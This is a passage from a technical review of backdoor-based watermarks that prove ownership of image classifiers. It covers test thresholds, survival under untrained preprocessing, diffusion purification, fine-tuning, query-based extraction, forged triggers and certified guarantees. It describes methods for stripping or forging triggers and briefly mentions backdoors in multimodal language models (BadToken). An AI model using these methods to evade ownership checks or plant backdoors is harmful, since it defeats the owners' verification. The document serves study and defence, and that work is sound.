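A higher threshold can also separate the two kinds of image. With 100 queries, the owner might want watermark samples to pass at least 99% of the time and untriggered images at most 1% of the time. Only thresholds from about 40 to 44 hits meet both conditions for the model trained without simulation, compared with about 30 to 80 for the model trained with it. The wider range helps because the owner sets the threshold before knowing what the suspect will do to the images.

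A lower threshold works less well. *DeepTracer* chose 20% after comparing many watermarked and unmarked models. Applied to ComMark with 100 queries, that threshold would wrongly flag an unmarked model 0.2% of the time, but untriggered WebP images would pass it 44% of the time, even after training with simulated preprocessing.

Leaving out images of the target class would improve the test with no downside. If about 90% of target-class images get the target label, the unmarked model gives that label to only about 0.5% of images from other classes. Untriggered WebP images would then reach 25 hits in about 20% of tests, instead of 78%, when the model is trained without simulation, and in less than 0.01%, instead of 8%, when it is trained with simulation.

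### When the answers are not independent

All these probabilities assume that the model's answers are independent of one another. For a single target label, that assumption can be badly wrong. An unmarked model that classifies every heavily compressed image as "frog" would match all 100 watermark samples if the target label is "frog", and none otherwise. Its average match rate over the ten possible targets is exactly 10%, the same as chance, yet one target in ten would give it a perfect score.

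Milder differences between models also matter. Suppose half of all unmarked models give the target label to 2% of the test images and the other half to 18%. The average is still 10%, but a randomly chosen model has about a 2.5% chance of reaching 25 hits, roughly 1,900 times the binomial figure. Calibrating on many unmarked models would reveal this spread.

The owner can also send the service the same images with and without the trigger and compare the number of hits. An unmarked model that often predicts "frog" will do so for both sets, so the difference should stay near zero if the trigger hardly changes the picture. For ComMark after WebP, the expected difference is 28 hits out of 100 without simulated preprocessing and 70 with it. If the two counts vary independently, the standard deviation of their difference is about 7 hits in the first case and 5 in the second.

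## Operations and attacks not simulated in training

Yang and colleagues trained and tested ComMark on the same ten operations, so their ablation measures how well the model learned those ten, but not how it would handle an operation left out of training. On CIFAR-10 they also tested an eleventh operation, apparently ordinary JPEG compression, but this was hardly a new kind of distortion for the model because ComMark's trigger is itself a JPEG-style compression.

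### A held-out test

To measure transfer, an owner could train on nine operations, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each of the ten. For a given operation, let $s_0$ be the watermark success rate without any simulation, $s_{10}$ the rate with all ten operations in training, and $s_9$ the rate with only the other nine. The share of the benefit that transfers is

$$T=\frac{s_9-s_0}{s_{10}-s_0}.$$

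For WebP on CIFAR-10, $s_0$ is 55.79% and $s_{10}$ is 88.56%. If training on the other nine operations gave 80%, about 74% of the gain from $s_0$ to $s_{10}$ would have transferred. The owner would also need to measure false activation in the same way.

Leaving out one operation at a time could be too lenient a test. WebP and JPEG2000 both discard fine detail, so a stricter test would leave out both at once. Some operations can't show any transfer of persistence. For example, the success rate under rounding of pixel values was already 100% without simulation, so only false activation could improve.

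### Stronger settings and chains of operations

A thief can also use a familiar operation at an unfamiliar strength. In the 2020 experiments with shrunken images, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply when images were shrunk by more than the four pixels simulated in training. Blur also does more damage as it gets stronger. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 73% of their strength at $\sigma=1$ but only 29% at $\sigma=2$. Stronger operations also reduce the model's accuracy, however. *REFINE* (2025) found that stronger transformations lowered the success rate of backdoors but also disturbed the features that models use to classify ordinary images.

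Several mild operations can add up to a strong one. Two blurs with $\sigma=1$ have the same effect as one with $\sigma=\sqrt2$. The order of operations also matters. If a server adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a row of pixels and then blurs it with the weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 6. If it blurs the row before adding the noise, the standard deviation stays at 10.

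Ten operations can be chained into 90 ordered pairs or 720 ordered triples. ComMark processes 2,500 watermark samples per epoch, enough for about 28 per pair but only three or four per triple. A model may not need to train on every chain, but its success rates on single operations are poor predictors of its success rate on a chain. On CIFAR-10, 98.77% of watermark samples survive blur and 88.56% survive WebP. If the losses were independent, 87% would survive both. But both operations remove fine detail, so together they may erase triggers that survive either one alone.

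### Triggers that pass through an autoencoder

An autoencoder trained on ordinary images tends to drop anything unusual, including a trigger, when it rebuilds an image. *Persistent Watermark for Image Classification Neural Networks by Penetrating the Autoencoder* (Li and Wang, 2021) addressed this by redesigning the trigger.

The owner can't inspect the thief's autoencoder, so they train $K$ substitutes, called shadow autoencoders. They start with a pattern $P$ that encodes their identity and adjust a stamp $T$ to minimise

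$$L(T)=\frac{1}{JK}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert B_k(x_j+T)-T\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert T-P\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $B_k$ is a shadow autoencoder and the $x_j$ are ordinary images that carry the stamp. The first term favours stamps that reappear after reconstruction, and the second keeps the stamp close to the identifying pattern. The owner then trains the classifier on stamped images, but not on reconstructed ones.

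Li and Wang put two stamps on 30 images each, or 0.1% of the training data, for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), which have ten classes each. They trained the shadow autoencoders on 40,000 images and the thief's autoencoder on 20,000 others. The table shows the share of trigger images that received the assigned label.

| Trigger | MNIST, no autoencoder | MNIST, autoencoder | Fashion-MNIST, no autoencoder | Fashion-MNIST, autoencoder |
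|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 98% | 21% | 100% | 19% |
| Ordinary stamp | 98% | 13% | 98% | 15% |
| Unrelated images | 100% | 12% | 100% | 11% |
| Wonder Filter, an earlier scheme | 100% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| Redesigned stamp | 100% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

The redesigned stamps used eight shadow autoencoders, and each stamp took about 14 minutes to compute. With only two shadow autoencoders, the success rate was 47% on MNIST and 37% on Fashion-MNIST. With four, it was 93% and 80%. The thief's autoencoder was not one of the shadow autoencoders, so these results suggest that simulating several versions of an operation helps a watermark survive a version that was not simulated.

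However, the test was narrow. The images were greyscale and 28 pixels across, and the thief's autoencoder apparently had the same design as the shadow ones. Li and Wang tested the same 60 stamped images they had used in training. They report the classifier's ordinary accuracy only without the autoencoder, so we don't know how much accuracy a thief would lose by using one.

### Purification with generative models

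Generative purification goes further than an autoencoder by damaging an image with blur or noise, then using a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, to fill in the missing detail. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) blurs each image and restores it with a text-to-image model, guided by a list of objects and a set of features from the unblurred image to preserve the content. A server can do this without knowing anything about the trigger.

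Their experiments include something close to a held-out test, a comparison of two backdoors, neither of which was trained with diffusion models. One uses an ordinary patch as its trigger. The other, PhysicalBA, also uses a patch but is trained with physical transformations, the approach that Li, Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2020. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

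| Processing of test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary patch | CIFAR-10, PhysicalBA | Imagenette, ordinary patch | Imagenette, PhysicalBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97.1% | 69.1% |
| Shrinking and padding | 2.9% | 91.1% | 1.1% | 85.3% |
| Masked autoencoder (BDMAE) | 0.7% | 16.1% | 1.6% | 20.5% |
| Diffusion (ZIP) | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Diffusion (DataElixir) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 46.2% |
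| Diffusion (SampDetox) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion (SemPurify) | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.3% |

On CIFAR-10, training with transformations protected the trigger from shrinking but not from any of the diffusion methods. On Imagenette, some protection transferred to the diffusion methods. The patch there was nine pixels wide instead of two, so more of it may have remained after purification. Size alone can't explain the difference, because an ordinary nine-pixel patch failed. PhysicalBA's training may have taught the model to recognise a damaged patch.

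PhysicalBA did worse on traffic signs, where even shrinking the images cut its success rate to 3%, about the same as for the ordinary patch. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 98% to 44%, so training had apparently not prepared the model for that much shrinking. On CIFAR-10, PhysicalBA's model still classified 91% of shrunken ordinary images correctly, compared with 58% for the model with the ordinary patch. Training on transformed images can therefore let a thief apply the same transformations with less loss of accuracy.

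SemPurify lowered the ordinary accuracy of PhysicalBA's models by 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4.2 on traffic signs and 0.5 on Imagenette. All three losses are within the five points that Lukas and colleagues allowed for a successful attack. SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per Imagenette photograph on a high-end graphics processor, or about 142 hours per million images. DataElixir took 15.3 seconds per photograph, so a million would take more than 4,200 hours.

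Purification doesn't defeat every trigger. *BDFirewall* (2025) reports that repeated diffusion steps tend to disrupt faint triggers but only partly remove conspicuous ones. In *BadToken* (2025), which attacks language models that accept images, backdoors still succeeded about half the time after purification with ZIP, and in one version of the attack, a patch still worked every time. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that DataElixir lowered success rates from 72–98% to 51–82%. It describes DataElixir as a data-level defence, so those figures may be for cleaned training images rather than cleaned queries.

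Purification can also increase false activation. In one *BadToken* test with noise as the trigger, the activation rate on images without the trigger apparently rose from 56% to 73%. The paper suggests that the model mistook errors in the restored images for the trigger.

Yang and colleagues did not test generative purification. ComMark's trigger may be especially vulnerable to it, because a diffusion model would generate new fine detail for every image, whether or not the image contains the trigger.

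### Changes to the model itself

Simulated preprocessing trains the model to respond to altered images. If a thief fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further, its parameters change too. No term in ComMark's loss measures how the watermark performs after such a change, so a watermark that survives blur could still disappear after a few epochs of fine-tuning.

A high success rate immediately after training does not show whether a watermark will survive operations and attacks that were not simulated in training. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025), four schemes all reached 100% success on a ResNet classifier when every trigger had the same target label, so only tests on modified models could distinguish them.

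ComMark did well in tests of attacks not simulated in training. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 98.10% after fine-tuning and above 95% after Yang and colleagues set the smallest 90% of the parameters to zero. But the fine-tuning, which lasted 100 epochs, updated only the last layer, which has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters. The layers that detect the trigger didn't change, and a thief has no reason to leave them unchanged. The researchers also didn't repeat these tests on a model trained without the processed copies, so the results don't show whether simulated preprocessing helped the watermark persist.

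### Watermarks in copies made through queries

A model extracted through queries starts with different parameters from the owner's model and usually never trains on a watermark sample. It can then inherit the watermark only if the owner's model's outputs on other images contain information about it. Training the owner's model on processed images does nothing to ensure this.

Yang and colleagues report high watermark success rates for extracted copies, but some of these copies barely work as classifiers. One copy of the traffic-sign model, made with Knockoff, an attack that queries the model with public images, had a watermark success rate of 100% but an accuracy of only 4.69%, compared with 94.06% for the original. A model that gave every image the target label would also have a 100% success rate, and its accuracy would equal the target class's share of the test set, which is a few per cent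 for many of the signs. The reported figures therefore don't show whether the watermark survived or the model collapsed to one answer.

Ordinary accuracy limits how far a copy can have collapsed. If a copy has accuracy $a$ on $C$ equally common classes, the share $r$ of untriggered images that get the target label satisfies

$$r\le 1-a+\frac1C .$$

This limit assumes that the copy classifies every target-class image correctly and that all its errors are target labels. The table gives the limit for several copies. In distillation, the thief has data similar to the owner's training set and trains the copy to match the outputs of the owner's model. The limit in the traffic-sign row is approximate because the classes are not equally common.

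| Copy | Ordinary accuracy | Watermark success rate | Highest possible rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff, full probabilities | 72.32% | 98.93% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Knockoff, full probabilities | 48.15% | 99.61% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, distillation, class labels only | 45.71% | 84.62% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, distillation, class labels only | 0.98% | 75.88% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, Knockoff, full probabilities | 4.69% | 100% | Over 95% |

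The first three copies must respond to the trigger, because even in the worst case they give the target label far less often without it. The last two rows don't show whether the copies respond to the trigger. Similar results occur with schemes other than ComMark. On the face dataset, a Knockoff copy with the older noise trigger had an accuracy of 1.00% and a success rate of 99.12%.

The missing control is to send each copy the same test images without the trigger and count the target labels. *X-Mark* (2026), a watermark for medical image datasets, includes this comparison in its ownership test, which checks whether the model gives the target class a significantly lower probability for untriggered images than for their watermarked versions. A collapsed model would fail because its outputs for both would be the same.

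A second control would be to extract copies from an unmarked model in the same way, to test whether the extraction procedure itself tends to produce models that give one answer disproportionately often. Copies with very low accuracy should also be given little weight, since they are useless to a thief.

One of the better results also needs checking, because Yang and colleagues report two accuracies, 77.57% and 88.12%, for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 copy. The watermark success rate is 98.13% in both tables, and the figures for all six rival schemes match too. The higher accuracy is identical to that of the original watermarked model, so it is probably a copying error. At 77.57%, the copy would still be accurate enough to support the claim that the watermark survived.

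### Forged triggers

Comparing a model's responses to images with and without the trigger rules out a collapsed model, but it doesn't show that the trigger belongs to the accuser. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) created different triggers that produce the same response as the original. They studied watermarks in published datasets, which the owner uses to test whether somebody trained a model on the data.

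The accused first searches the dataset for watermark samples. An analysis of image frequencies identified them with over 99% accuracy for five of the six watermarking methods and 90.2% for the sixth. The accused then trains a clean model on the remaining images and uses a small generator network to make a new trigger from random noise. The generator's loss has one term for making the accused model respond to the new trigger as it does to the original, and another for keeping the clean model's outputs unchanged.

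Li and colleagues compared original and forged triggers in 32 combinations of trigger, dataset and network. The forged trigger's success rate was at most 1.2 percentage points below the original's and was sometimes higher. For a faint line on ImageNet pictures, the forged trigger's rate was 86.9% and the original's was 81.0%. The forged triggers looked different from the originals but gave similar results in the paired statistical tests.

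The paper also proves that no test based only on a model's responses can distinguish two triggers that produce the same distribution of responses. This follows almost directly from the definition. The experiments matter more because they show that an accused party can find such triggers. An owner can rebut a forged trigger by showing that their own was time-stamped before the model's release, if the forger has no equally early time stamp.

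This attack is harder against a watermarked model because the owner publishes no dataset to search. But a suspect who runs the server receives the owner's test images and might recognise them as watermark samples. The suspect could then train a generator against the stolen copy. Simulated preprocessing offers no obvious defence, since it trains the model to ignore ten known operations and a generator can search for any pattern that works.

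Yang and colleagues tested a different kind of dispute, in which the adversary first used 20% of the queries to add a square trigger to the copy, then completed the extraction with the other 80%. ComMark's watermark survived, but the copy stopped responding to the square. This order favoured the owner, because a thief could instead add the square after the extraction.

### Guarantees for a range of changes

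No list of simulated attacks is complete. Certified verification instead proves that a watermark will survive every change up to a certain size. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for text-to-image models, but it covers changes to the model's weights, not to images.

The owner trains the generator so that a private classifier misreads its pictures in a chosen way, for example by labeling pictures generated from one class prompt as another class. No trigger is necessary. To test a suspect model, a trusted authority obtains a copy of its weights, adds random noise to them many times, generates pictures, and measures how often the private classifier gives the chosen answer. Training with the same kind of noise makes this rate stable. The noise is strongest in the layers that change most during fine-tuning.

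Let $\delta_l$ be the thief's change to the weights of layer $l$ and $\sigma_l$ the noise level in that layer. The guarantee covers every change for which

$$\sqrt{\sum_l\frac{\lVert\delta_l\rVert_2^2}{\sigma_l^2}}\le R .$$

For every such change, the expected score stays above the threshold for claiming ownership if $R$ is within a radius that Qi and colleagues compute from the marked model's scores. The threshold depends on the accepted error rate, and its derivation assumes a known upper limit on an unmarked model's score and uses statistical approximations.

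A simplified case shows how the radius arises. Suppose the score reaches at least $s$ in a share $P$ of the noise draws. After a change of size $R$, the expected score is still at least

$$s\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P)-R\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s=0.9$ and $P=0.99$, this lower limit is 0.82 at $R=1$ and 0.57 at $R=2$. If the threshold is 0.6, the guarantee holds up to about $R=1.9$.

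On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the certified radius was 1.48 at the standard noise level, compared with 0.81 for a version with equal noise in every layer. If the noise level were 0.01 throughout the model, a radius of 1.48 would allow a total change across all the weights of only about 0.015 in Euclidean length.

The researchers also tested deliberate changes with lengths of 0.2 to 0.8 and still detected the watermark 96.5% to 100% of the time, at a false positive rate of one in a million. If these lengths and the certified range use the same measure of distance, the attacks lie far outside that range, so the watermark survived them in experiments but isn't guaranteed to.

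A copy trained from scratch on the model's outputs has entirely different weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover extraction either. The authority also needs the suspect's weights, which the owner of a classifier behind an online service usually can't get. Qi and colleagues cite certified watermarks for classifiers from 2022 and 2023, but those guarantees also hold only for limited changes to the parameters, so they don't cover a server that leaves the stolen classifier untouched and blurs the owner's queries.
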